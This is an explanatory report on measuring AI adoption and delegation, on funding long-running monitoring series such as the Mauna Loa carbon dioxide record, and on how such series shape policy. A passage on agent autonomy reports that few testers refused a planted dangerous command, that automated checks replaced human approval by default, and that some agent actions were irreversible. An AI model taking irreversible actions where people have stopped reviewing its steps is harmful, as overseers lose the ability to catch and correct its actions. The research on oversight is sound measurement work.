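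These headline figures don't measure how much work people do with AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

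### The Census Bureau's change of question

Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent by late 2025.

The question missed a lot of ordinary office use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that 21 percent of EU firms with AI use it in production, while 35 percent use it in marketing and sales. In European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The paper applies this ratio to the American figure for early 2025, about 7 percent, and estimates that 34 percent of American firms were using AI for some purpose.

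In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions". The first result was 17.3 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that charts the Census data. The new wording therefore multiplied the figure by about 1.7. The European pattern would have predicted 45 percent by then. The economists suspect that Eurostat's list of eight technologies reminds firms of uses that a general question misses. The European ratio was a poor substitute for an overlap between the old and new Census questions.

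The old and new questions don't overlap in the published series, and a government shutdown left a gap between them. The Census Bureau could have measured the difference between the two versions by giving each to a random half of the firms for a few months. A single ratio can't correct for the break now, because the jump varied so much by industry. By Allen's figures, reported AI use went from about 5 to 12 percent in manufacturing and from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services.

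Joining the two stretches without an adjustment gives a rise from 3.7 to 24.6 percent in three years. About a third of that rise comes from the change in wording. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use at large firms seemed to have fallen from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. The question's wording changed two months later, so later data can't show whether the dip was real.

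Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Census economist opposed the new wording because it meant starting the data series again. Ramp, which sells finance software, supports the change because so much AI use is in the back office. The new question measures diffusion better, and asking both the old and new questions for a time would have met the economist's objection.

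The new series lasted less than a year before the wording changed again. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that since 19 October 2026 the Census Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI, to comply with a presidential order. The question's examples now include marketing and coding, whereas the November 2025 version mentioned machine learning and voice recognition. The strange name could lead fewer firms to say yes, and the more familiar examples could lead more to do so. Simply comparing results from before and after the change can't separate the two effects.

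The last results under the old name show that, among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's average of six surveys rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. That increase is a safer basis for argument than any comparison with 2023.

### What company records add

AI companies and software makers can observe AI use directly instead of relying on people's memory. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population uses AI, up from 16.3 percent in the second half of 2025. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports Microsoft's second-quarter figure as 18.8 percent. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent, and the United States came 21st with 33.0 percent. The average was 28.8 percent in richer countries and 16.2 percent in poorer ones, and the gap was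 widening.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) lists the limitations of this series. The series covers only selected websites and apps, so it leaves out use of the AI built into a word processor. Data are limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and the figures for some countries are regional averages. The omissions may help explain why Microsoft's American figure for early 2026, 31.3 percent, is far below the result of the Real-Time Population Survey, in which about half of respondents used generative AI outside work.

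OpenAI and Anthropic can also measure what people ask for without staff reading the conversations. An AI classifier sorts the conversations into categories, and researchers see only the totals. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study for OpenAI by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 to 73 percent of the total in a year. Most of the shift came from existing users rather than newcomers. The study left out business accounts, which would have raised the share of work messages.

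Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with its Claude models by task, purpose and output, and by how the user works with the model. It counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an order, such as "translate this document", or only sends back corrections. This measures delegation only loosely, because someone who reads every line of the translation still counts as automating.

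One company's users are also a poor sample of the population. About 4 percent of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's study concerned programming, compared with 35 percent of Claude use in February 2026. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) linked to usage records, only 12 percent of respondents were women, and about 30 percent had computing or mathematical jobs, which make up 4 percent of American employment.

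The results also depend on when conversations are sampled. Personal conversations make up around 35 percent of Claude chats on weekdays and almost 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of the index each used data from a single week. Since the June 2026 edition, Anthropic has sampled conversations every day, which makes such distortions less likely but also changes the method.

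A new classifier, like any new instrument, can cause a break in the series. Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's researchers from checking its labels against the original conversations. They could instead test each new classifier on a fixed set of conversations donated by volunteers and labelled by people, much as NOAA checks its analyser with a target gas.

### When the mix of uses changes

Suppose people delegate 50 percent of their coding to AI and 30 percent of their writing, and that these habits stay the same while coding becomes more popular:

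| | Share of use, year 1 | Share of use, year 2 | Delegated in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Writing | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Total delegated | 38% | 42% | |

The total for year 1 is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30, or 38 percent. For year 2 it is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30, or 42 percent. Overall delegation rose by four percentage points, although nobody delegated more of either task.

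The remedy is to publish the rate for each task, along with a second total that keeps each task's year 1 share. Here that total stays at 38 percent. It shows whether habits have changed, while the ordinary total still shows how much work AI does alone. The fixed shares need replacing every few years because they give no weight to kinds of work that didn't exist in the first year.

The two totals can even move in opposite directions. In its September 2025 report Anthropic found that 77 percent of business use through its API was automated, compared with about 50 percent on Claude.ai. The API lets a company's own software send requests to the model, and Claude.ai is the chat website. In the March 2026 edition Anthropic (2026) reported that collaborative use had risen slightly in both. But The Decoder (2026) notes that coding was moving from the chat site to the API. If automation fell by one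 point in each, to 76 and 49 percent, while the API grew from 20 to 40 percent of all use, the total would still rise from 55 to 60 percent. (The two API shares are invented.)

Anthropic has made one calculation of this kind. It rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared ordinary conversations with sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which the model writes and runs programs. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. For instance, the median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

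The mix of users can also change. Following the same people over time keeps newcomers from distorting the trend, but those people gain experience, and experienced Claude Code users delegate more. Reporting newcomers and experienced users separately is better.

### Four candidate series for delegation

An official delegation series does not yet exist. These four quantities could each support one:

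| Quantity | Source | How to collect it | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of unattended runs | Logs of AI companies, or of firms that use agents | Time each run from a person's instruction until the agent stops | Faster models shorten runs even if people delegate just as much |
| Actions approved without reading | Records of approval prompts | Slip in fake dangerous requests and count how many people approve | People may be less careful in a test than in their own work |
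| Decisions an agent may take alone | Permission settings and company rules | Ask the same firms every year about a fixed list, such as paying a bill or deleting data | Practice may differ from the rules |
| Ability to return to manual work | Timed exercises | Have randomly chosen staff do ordinary tasks without AI, and record time and mistakes | Firms may prepare for the exercise or choose easy tasks |

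Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. The longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, which a series that reported only the median would have missed. The longest runs then became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday, so the direction of the trend is hard to read from a few months of data. METR's time horizon is no substitute for data on run length, because it is measured in human working time.

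People outside Anthropic can measure the same quantity. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code logs with records of code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. This method doesn't require Anthropic to publish anything, but it covers only firms willing to share their logs.

Approval rates are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans. Most of the requested actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't show that people had stopped reading the requests. A test with a known answer is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal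 rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the rate among ordinary users is probably higher. Anthropic also used the result to argue for a product change. On 14 August 2026, an automated check began to replace human approval as the default for new sessions on most of its plans. Before the change, newcomers let Claude act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. A jump in these figures after August would largely reflect Anthropic's choice of default.

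Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seemed to have switched from checking each step to intervening when something went wrong. A series on approvals therefore needs a companion series on interruptions.

Anthropic's API data give a rough first measure of the decisions that agents take alone. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements and couldn't see whether someone reviewed the work later. A yearly survey of firms would be slower but could include questions about later review. The questions should cover specific decisions and sums of money, since a question about whether agents are "autonomous" would mean something different in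 ten years.

Usage logs don't measure whether people could go back to working without AI. In Anthropic's survey, 68 percent of respondents said they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated most said so as often as the rest. Anthropic cautions that skills can erode even as people report learning more. Exercises in which people work without AI would test whether they still have the skills, but they need a baseline from people who still do the work by hand, collected before those people retire or lose practice.

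### What economic statistics miss

If AI does a growing share of a country's work, it should eventually affect output, productivity and wages. *Counting AI*, a proposal from the American think tank Brookings, argues that official statistics will understate the benefits. National accounts treat much of what firms spend on preparing data and adapting AI as a running cost when it is an investment, so measured productivity can fall while firms reorganise and rise only later. Price indexes often miss improvements in quality, so if a model becomes twice as useful at the same price, recorded output may not change. Free services hardly appear in the figures. Brookings adds that the statistics also miss some harms, such as greater exposure to hacking and losses to writers and artists whose work AI companies use, so some corrections would lower the figures.

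Brookings proposes an AI Intensity Index to show how heavily each industry and region uses AI. AI providers already count the tokens their models process, and a public body could convert these counts into a common unit. The index would distinguish a firm that uses AI once a fortnight from one that uses it all day, which the Census survey does not. But tokens measure text rather than work. Anthropic found that conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. The index would also double if a new model used twice as many tokens to answer the same questions. It would depend on AI providers' own records, so it would need the safeguards those records require.

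Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, also called the Takeoff Tracker, starts from the other end. Every month it grades 12 economic indicators, including output growth, productivity, interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. The grading has fixed rules:

1. Fit a straight-line trend to each indicator, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measure how its noise behaves.
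2. Simulate many possible paths after 2019 on the assumption that the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level.
3. Compare the average of the latest year with those paths. A value higher than 80 percent of them is mild evidence of a takeoff, and one higher than 95 percent is strong evidence.

Two indicators rate as strong, three as mild and seven as neutral, and the lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". By chance alone, 20 percent of the 12 indicators, or 2.4, would rate as mild or strong, so five is not very many. The strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before modern AI, so comparing them with 2010 counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. The lab chose this deliberately, but it means a strong rating is not by itself evidence of AI's influence.

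The economist William Nordhaus, whose 2021 paper inspired the tracker, had also proposed watching for productivity growth that the standard accounts miss. The lab left this measure out because nobody regularly publishes an estimate, but it plans to add one. The tracker could therefore miss the very gains that concern Brookings. But bad accounting is probably not the main reason the figures look so ordinary. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the previous three years.

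## Keeping a series running for decades

The carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa has come close to ending at least five times, mainly for lack of money. Charles David Keeling kept it going on a string of short grants until his death in 2005. His son Ralph took over and has also spent much of his time finding sponsors.

### How the Keelings paid for their curve

Money first ran short in November 1958, eight months after the measurements began, because the International Geophysical Year was ending. The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024) recounts that the chemist Hans Suess offered about $10,000 set aside for his own research.

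Congress cut federal science budgets in 1963. The programme needed roughly $100,000 a year, and staff on the mountain heard that the observatory would probably close. Keeling had to give up his continuous measurements in Antarctica, and in the spring of 1964 the Mauna Loa record stopped too. Scripps Institution of Oceanography blames the budget cuts, while the American Institute of Physics adds that the analyser broke down. Keeling used the breakdown to argue for a full-time technician, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the work to continue. He later wrote that such programmes "have no particular priority in the funding world" (quoted in Hawaiʻi Public Radio, *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close*, 2025).

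In 1965 a panel of presidential advisers recommended measuring carbon dioxide for at least several more decades, but the recommendation secured only minimal funding for a few years. By 1970 the programme was in danger again.

Part of the trouble was that NSF's job was to fund new science, and its officials saw Keeling's work as "routine monitoring". They asked him to separate the research in his proposal from the routine work so that another agency could pay for the routine work, but he didn't reply. Morgan and Keeling (2025) write in *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* that one NSF manager demanded two discoveries a year from the record as a condition of funding.

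NSF had a reasonable point, since money spent on an old series can't fund new experiments. But *The Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) argues that the distinction between research and routine measurement is not very useful for long-term monitoring. In the 1990s, Keeling used his long records to show that the growing season in the northern hemisphere had become longer. He could not have promised that discovery in a grant application 20 years earlier.

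NSF and NOAA officials also tried to move all carbon dioxide monitoring to NOAA, which would have avoided paying two groups to measure the same gas. At the start of 1981 NSF was about to end its support and NOAA was ready to take over. The director of Scripps appealed to Edward Frieman, head of research at the Department of Energy, who agreed to pay.

The new Reagan administration soon announced that it would stop the department's funding for carbon dioxide monitoring. Al Gore, then a congressman, held a hearing in March 1981, and after a year of bad publicity the government partly backed down. According to the American Institute of Physics, all these struggles were over barely $200,000 a year.

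By about 2010 Ralph Keeling was receiving around $700,000 a year from NSF and the Department of Energy. After NSF withdrew, he cut staff until he could run the programme on about $350,000. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* describes his 2013 public appeal, which at first brought in only a few small gifts. NOAA would not absorb the programme this time, because the value of having two networks lay in their independence. Business did not fill the gap either. A weather company that had planned 100 greenhouse gas stations was running 25 and had almost no customers.

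In 2014 the philanthropists Wendy and Eric Schmidt gave $500,000 over five years. That was less than a third of even the reduced annual budget, but Monroe reports in *Wendy and Eric Schmidt Award $500,000 Grant to Keeling Curve* that it would let the group restart some measurements and work through a three-year backlog of air samples. The couple later gave another $1 million, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *$1.45M Grants Support Keeling Curve, Ocean pH Programs*.

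### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 1963 Charles Keeling could turn from one agency to another for funding. His son Ralph Keeling told Hawaiʻi Public Radio in 2025 that the new threat felt bigger because the government wanted to cut NSF, NASA and NOAA at once. Scripps also depends on NOAA for an annual grant, people who collect air samples, and the observatory itself. Closing the observatory would interrupt both the Scripps and NOAA carbon dioxide series.

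News reports often run together what the government proposed and what it did. They also tend to treat the loss of a report or website as the loss of the data behind it. This is how the main cases stood in late 2026:

| Programme | Decision | Collecting data | Publishing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauna Loa Observatory | Funding cut proposed for 2026 and again for 2027 | Continues | Continues |
| Ocean Observatories Initiative | Removal of four of five arrays begun, then halted | One array out of the water | Continues for the other arrays |
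| Arctic Report Card | NOAA support ended | Continues, says NOAA | Data public, but the report has lost its publisher |
| Climate.gov | Staff dismissed | Not directly affected | Data public but hard to find |
| Fleming Fund | Closed | Laboratories in poorer countries lose support | Fewer results to report |

The proposed NOAA budget for 2026 would have given climate research no money and abolished the agency's research office (Eos, 2025), but Congress kept the office. The government repeated the request for 2027, and in November 2026 a Senate committee again refused (Gerard, 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*). The committee's draft bill would give NOAA $6.2 billion, about as much as in 2026, but it is not yet law.

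A stable total can hide losses. NOAA laid off hundreds of people in early 2025. The National Snow and Ice Data Center, which tracks the planet's ice, stopped maintaining some of its data products that May after NOAA withdrew support.

The Ocean Observatories Initiative cost $386 million to build, and its planners meant it to run for about 30 years. Space Daily's *The five deep-sea arrays of the Ocean Observatories Initiative* (2026) reports that crews removed five floating stations from the sea off Oregon and Washington in September 2025. On 21 May 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would dismantle four of the network's five arrays. It dropped the plan 28 days later, after senators from both parties objected. By then the whole Endurance array, which included those stations, was out of the water. NSF's *Update on Ocean Observatories Initiative* says the agency will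 work out how to put the array back after servicing.

A series has more defenders when its numbers help people in their daily work than when it matters only to specialists. The network had users who noticed when it failed. One fisherman told a local radio station that he checked the buoys every time he left port, and when NSF changed course, it cited the concerns of people who relied on the data.

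The Arctic Report Card had appeared every year since 2006 and drew on about 100 scientists. NOAA stopped coordinating it in August 2026, but told ABC News that it would keep collecting and publishing its data (*Federal government ends support for key Arctic climate report* (2026)). Colman (2026) reported in *NOAA to end support for Arctic climate change report* that nobody yet knew where the next edition would appear.

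After the government dismissed the team behind Climate.gov, a site with nearly a million visitors a month in 2021, three former employees began re-creating it as Climate.us. They raised about $280,000 from the public, recruited some 80 scientists as volunteers, and launched the site in June 2026. A further gift will fund it until at least February 2027, according to NPR's *Ex-NOAA employees re-create a valuable climate data site shut down by Trump* (2026).

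Volunteers could do this because the data still existed. Nobody can now measure the sea off Oregon for the months when the instruments were in a warehouse. If money is short, it therefore makes sense to protect data collection first. But data that nobody can find have little influence on policy. With fewer staff watching, a series may also stop without anyone outside the agency noticing.

The Fleming Fund's closure directly affects data collection. Britain set up the £265 million programme in 2015 to help countries in Africa and Asia test for resistant bacteria, and decided in 2025 to end it as it cut foreign aid. A laboratory that has received an expensive machine still needs chemicals and trained staff every year.

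### Five forms of backing

**A university group** can draw on several sponsors, and its researchers have a scientific interest in improving the record. Scripps Institution of Oceanography argues that access to several sponsors protected Keeling when one agency changed its priorities. The main weaknesses are short grants and reliance on a few people. Morgan and Keeling estimate that fewer than 30 people in the world make sustained measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The Scripps record survived its founder's death partly because his son had trained in the same field and worked with him.

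A government agency can run a far larger network than a research institution can. NOAA measures greenhouse gases at more than 50 stations, while Scripps measures them at about a dozen. NOAA also has permanent staff, at least in normal times. But one budget decision can affect every station at once. By late 2013, NOAA's monitoring division had lost 12 percent of its budget in two years, and the agency had stopped measuring at ten sites.

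Laws usually govern how a statistical office collects and releases data, but they don't always protect its head. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Such revisions are normal because some employers send their answers late. President Trump claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged and dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The law gave her a four-year term but allowed the president to end it early.

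The bureau's staff kept publishing. A government shutdown that autumn damaged the series more visibly, because the bureau couldn't carry out its household survey for October. That month has no official unemployment rate, the first such gap since 1948. A statistical office therefore needs protected funding for fieldwork as well as protection for its director.

**An endowment** removes the need to keep applying for grants. In 1889 John Bennet Lawes, an English fertiliser manufacturer, put £100,000 into a trust to continue his farming experiments at Rothamsted. The oldest, on a wheat field called Broadbalk, has run since 1843. But an endowment may not keep up with inflation and growing ambitions, and public grants now pay for much of Rothamsted's work.

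An endowment must equal the yearly cost divided by the share of the fund that trustees can safely spend each year. If that share is 4 percent, Ralph Keeling's reduced budget of $350,000 would require $8.75 million, and the earlier budget of $700,000 would require $17.5 million. These are modest sums for a major donor, but Keeling found that atmospheric monitoring was an unusual cause for philanthropy, and he expected private donors to want proof of stable government support before committing.

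**Assessed payments under a treaty** spread the cost over many governments. EMEP, Europe's programme for monitoring air pollution that crosses borders, has run since 1977. A protocol signed in 1984 requires member countries to pay fixed shares of its central costs each year, based on what each can afford. No single parliament can end the programme by cutting its own contribution.

The payments cover only the central laboratories and computer modelling, so each country has to fund its own stations and can let them close. Governments can also pay late or leave the treaty. The arrangement has still held up better than most. It works best for a problem that crosses borders, where each country wants to know what its neighbours are doing.

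### Who runs and pays for AI measurement

The main public efforts to track AI are young, and none has backing as firm as EMEP's:

| Series or report | Operator | Source of money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | METR, a non-profit | Private foundations | Needs AI companies' cooperation |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, a non-profit | Mostly gifts, some commissioned work | Relies partly on other people's test scores |
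| AI Index, yearly since 2017 | Stanford University | University and sponsors, which have included AI companies | Mainly compiles other people's series |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | UK AI Security Institute | British government | Ministers can change its task |
| International AI Safety Report | Panel of experts from many countries | Mainly the British government | Reviews evidence and runs no tests of its own |

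METR had about 30 staff in April 2026. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, reports that METR accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies but no money. Taking credits protects METR's reputation better than taking payment would, but the credits are still worth a lot because METR has to run expensive models for hours. A company could withdraw them, or refuse early access to its models, after a result it disliked.

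Epoch AI's experience shows why measurement projects should disclose their funding from the start. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many outsiders learned of this only around the time OpenAI announced a high score on the test in December 2024. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. The arrangement gave critics a reason to doubt the score, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

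The UK institute has public money and technical staff, and its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on two years of testing. But it is part of a ministry, and it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work towards crime and national security. A future minister could just as easily drop the trends report. The International AI Safety Report also depends on the institute for its secretariat.

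*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which governments would build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how people use them, starting with small pilot projects. Otherwise, they argued, officials would depend on companies for information and notice problems too late. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was proposing public scrutiny of his own industry. The UK institute now does much of the testing they had in mind, but it has no legal duty to continue any particular series.

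Having a government run the series has a drawback too, because a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome alarming results. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends using several evaluators with different incentives so that no single interest controls the results.

### What "decades" means for AI

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would double ten times over a three-year grant, growing about a thousandfold. A yearly report is too slow to track something changing that fast, and the panel behind the International AI Safety Report has already issued shorter updates between editions.

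No test in use today is likely to last 20 years, so planning for 2050 might seem pointless. Even METR's unit of measurement may stop making sense, because METR has to time people who can do a task without AI, and they may become hard to find.

But some of the most important changes are slower. It may take many years for an office to lose the ability to work without AI, or for a profession to stop training newcomers. Laws also last much longer than AI models, and someone judging in 2040 whether a 2027 law worked will need figures from before it took effect. It therefore makes sense to plan for the organisation, its archive and its slower surveys to last for decades. Each capability test only needs to last long enough to overlap with the next one.

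### A minimum design

A new AI series could start with five arrangements:

1. **Two independent operators.** A non-profit and a government institute, preferably in different countries, would each test the same models. They should share some tasks, so that their results are comparable, and keep others separate, so that one faulty or leaked test doesn't spoil both series. Each needs its own agreement for access to models.

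2. **More than one funder.** Suppose a grant comes up for renewal every three years, with a 90 percent chance of success each time. The chance of surviving ten renewals is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. With two funders, either of which could keep the series going alone until the operator replaced the other, the chance is 0.99^10, or 90 percent. The calculation assumes that the funders' decisions are independent. NSF, NOAA and the Department of Energy all depended on the same president and Congress, so a foundation or a foreign government would have been a better second funder than another federal agency. AI companies could also pay a compulsory levy, as EMEP's members do, if they had no say in how the operators spent it.

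3. **Archived data and tests.** The operators should store the tasks, the scoring software, the human completion times and everything the models wrote, with copies in at least two places. They should also keep some reference models with public weights. Rothamsted has stored samples of crops and soil since the 1840s, and researchers have since tested them for pollutants that nobody was looking for at the time. Old AI transcripts could likewise show when a behaviour first appeared, even if nobody thought to count it then.

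4. **A publication date fixed in law.** Britain's Climate Change Act requires an independent committee to report to Parliament on progress by 30 June each year. An AI law could require capability figures every quarter and surveys of delegation every year. If an operator couldn't get access to a model, it would have to publish that fact on the same date. The law should also require a regular review of whether each test still measures what it is supposed to. Issues in Science and Technology goes further and proposes that tests expire unless someone revalidates them. An expiry rule should leave time to run the old and new tests side by side.

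5. **A named successor.** The funding contract should say who takes over if an operator closes, loses its independence or stops publishing. The successor should hold a copy of the archive and rerun part of the test every year. Otherwise it may find out only after the original staff have left that the instructions were incomplete.

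## Judging whether a series changed policy

Supporters of a measurement series often credit it with laws and treaties that had several causes. Four checks make such a claim easier to judge:

1. Find the series in the text of the decision, and see whether officials calculated anything from it or only mentioned it.
2. Check that the data came out before the officials made up their minds.
3. Look for other causes at work at the same time.
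4. Ask what would probably have happened without the series.

The last check, whether the policy would have changed without the series, is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened. It helps to ask whether other evidence would have become available anyway, and whether the decision would still have made sense without the series and its numbers.

### What the carbon dioxide record changed

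The Mauna Loa record passes the first check early. In November 1965, President Johnson's science advisers published a pollution report whose appendix on carbon dioxide used Keeling's data. But Revelle led the group that wrote the appendix, and Keeling was one of its five members. The citation shows that the people behind the record could reach the White House, but not that the record had persuaded outsiders. Johnson had also told Congress that February that burning fossil fuels was steadily adding carbon dioxide to the air.

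The appendix warned of possible climate changes by 2000. The only countermeasure it discussed was spreading reflective particles over the ocean. It didn't suggest burning less coal or oil, and no agency had to act on the warning.

In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The estimate came from climate models, but Keeling's measurements had already shown that carbon dioxide was rising, so the panel could concentrate on the effects.

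Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 for many reasons besides Keeling's record. A 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, had drawn attention to the warming effect of methane and other gases. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole had led to the Montreal Protocol, which gave governments a model for acting together. The American summer of 1988 was hot and dry, and the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming had begun. The US government also preferred a panel controlled by governments to one run by independent scientists. Keeling had published evidence of the rise in carbon dioxide 28 years earlier, so his record can't explain why governments acted in 1988.

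Without Keeling, scientists would still have discovered the rise in carbon dioxide. By the mid-1980s they could measure old air trapped in Antarctic ice, and NOAA might have started its own measurements in the 1970s. A reasonable guess is that his record brought the discovery forward by 10 to 20 years. Monroe writes that the curve was getting serious attention by the early 1970s and played a key role in launching research into the climate effects of carbon dioxide. Monroe was writing for Scripps, Keeling's own institution, but the claim is modest and fits the other evidence.

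The Mauna Loa record's effect on emissions is much harder to find. The average carbon dioxide concentration there was about 352 ppm in 1988, when governments founded the IPCC, and 427 ppm in 2025, so about two thirds of the rise since 1959 has come since 1988. Emissions might have grown even faster without climate policy, but knowing about the rise was clearly not enough to stop it.

### The endangerment finding and its repeal

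The US Supreme Court mentioned Mauna Loa's 1959 average of 316 ppm of carbon dioxide as background in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to act, because the agency's reasons were unrelated to science.

According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, EPA issued its endangerment finding in December 2009, concluding that carbon dioxide and five other gases or groups of gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding became the basis for limits on vehicle emissions, and EPA made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities. EPA worded the 2009 finding in terms of the gases' concentrations in the air, which is what the series measures.

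On 18 February 2026, EPA published its repeal of the endangerment finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its August 2025 proposal had argued, among other things, that climate science was too uncertain. The final rule leaves out climate science and relies on legal arguments, according to *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*. EPA now argues that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover pollutants without direct local or regional effects, that new American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile.

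The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). A coalition of 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties had sued in March, and several other groups brought their own cases. The litigation was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

EPA dropped the policy without disputing any carbon dioxide measurements. If the courts accept its main legal argument, later administrations won't be able to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act either, and the measurements will no longer trigger any duty under that law, however high the concentration goes.

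### Lead in blood and lead in petrol

Lead is a stronger case. American refiners had added it to petrol since the 1920s as a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. From 1976 to 1980 the team running the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II) chose a sample of 27,801 people in 64 areas, asked 16,563 of them for blood, and got it from 61 percent of those asked. Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average blood lead had fallen by about 37 percent during the survey, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL), as refiners used less lead.

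NHANES II can't have caused the first health-based limit on lead in petrol, because EPA issued that limit in December 1973, before the survey began. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), who drafted the limit at EPA, recall the process in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The lead industry paid for most of the research on lead and insisted that lead in the air hardly mattered. EPA had so little data linking lead in air to lead in blood that it gave up on targeting a particular level in the air. It acted when it did because an environmental group went to court and the judges gave the agency 30 days to decide. Part of the fall in blood lead that NHANES II later recorded was therefore a result of policy.

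The survey mattered more in the next dispute. Early in 1982 EPA was considering relaxing the limit. Health experts objected, and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) used the survey to argue that cutting lead in petrol had reduced the amount in people's bodies. In October EPA tightened the limit instead. A federal appeals court upheld most of EPA's reasoning in 1983 and relied heavily on the survey, but criticised the agency for not estimating the health effects of other possible limits.

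EPA's economists made that estimate for the next rule. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, calculated from the survey how blood lead depended on petrol:

blood lead due to petrol, in µg/dL = 2.14 × (tonnes of lead used in petrol per day ÷ 100)

Refiners used an average of 426 tonnes of lead a day in petrol during the survey. At 2.14 µg/dL of blood lead for every 100 tonnes used per day, petrol accounted for about 9 µg/dL, more than half of the lead in the average American's blood.

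Two things that fall together need not be cause and effect, so the economists tested other explanations:

| Other explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The laboratory's readings drifted | Hidden control samples showed no trend |
| Children ate less lead paint | Adults' levels fell almost as much, and removal programmes reached under 0.2% of homes with lead paint |
| Food contained less lead | Federal estimates showed no downward trend, and the model allowed for lead in canned food |
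| The survey team visited different cities at different times | Adjusting for location changed the effect of petrol by only about 5% |
| Something else was falling over the same years | Adding a time trend reduced the effect of petrol by only 23% |

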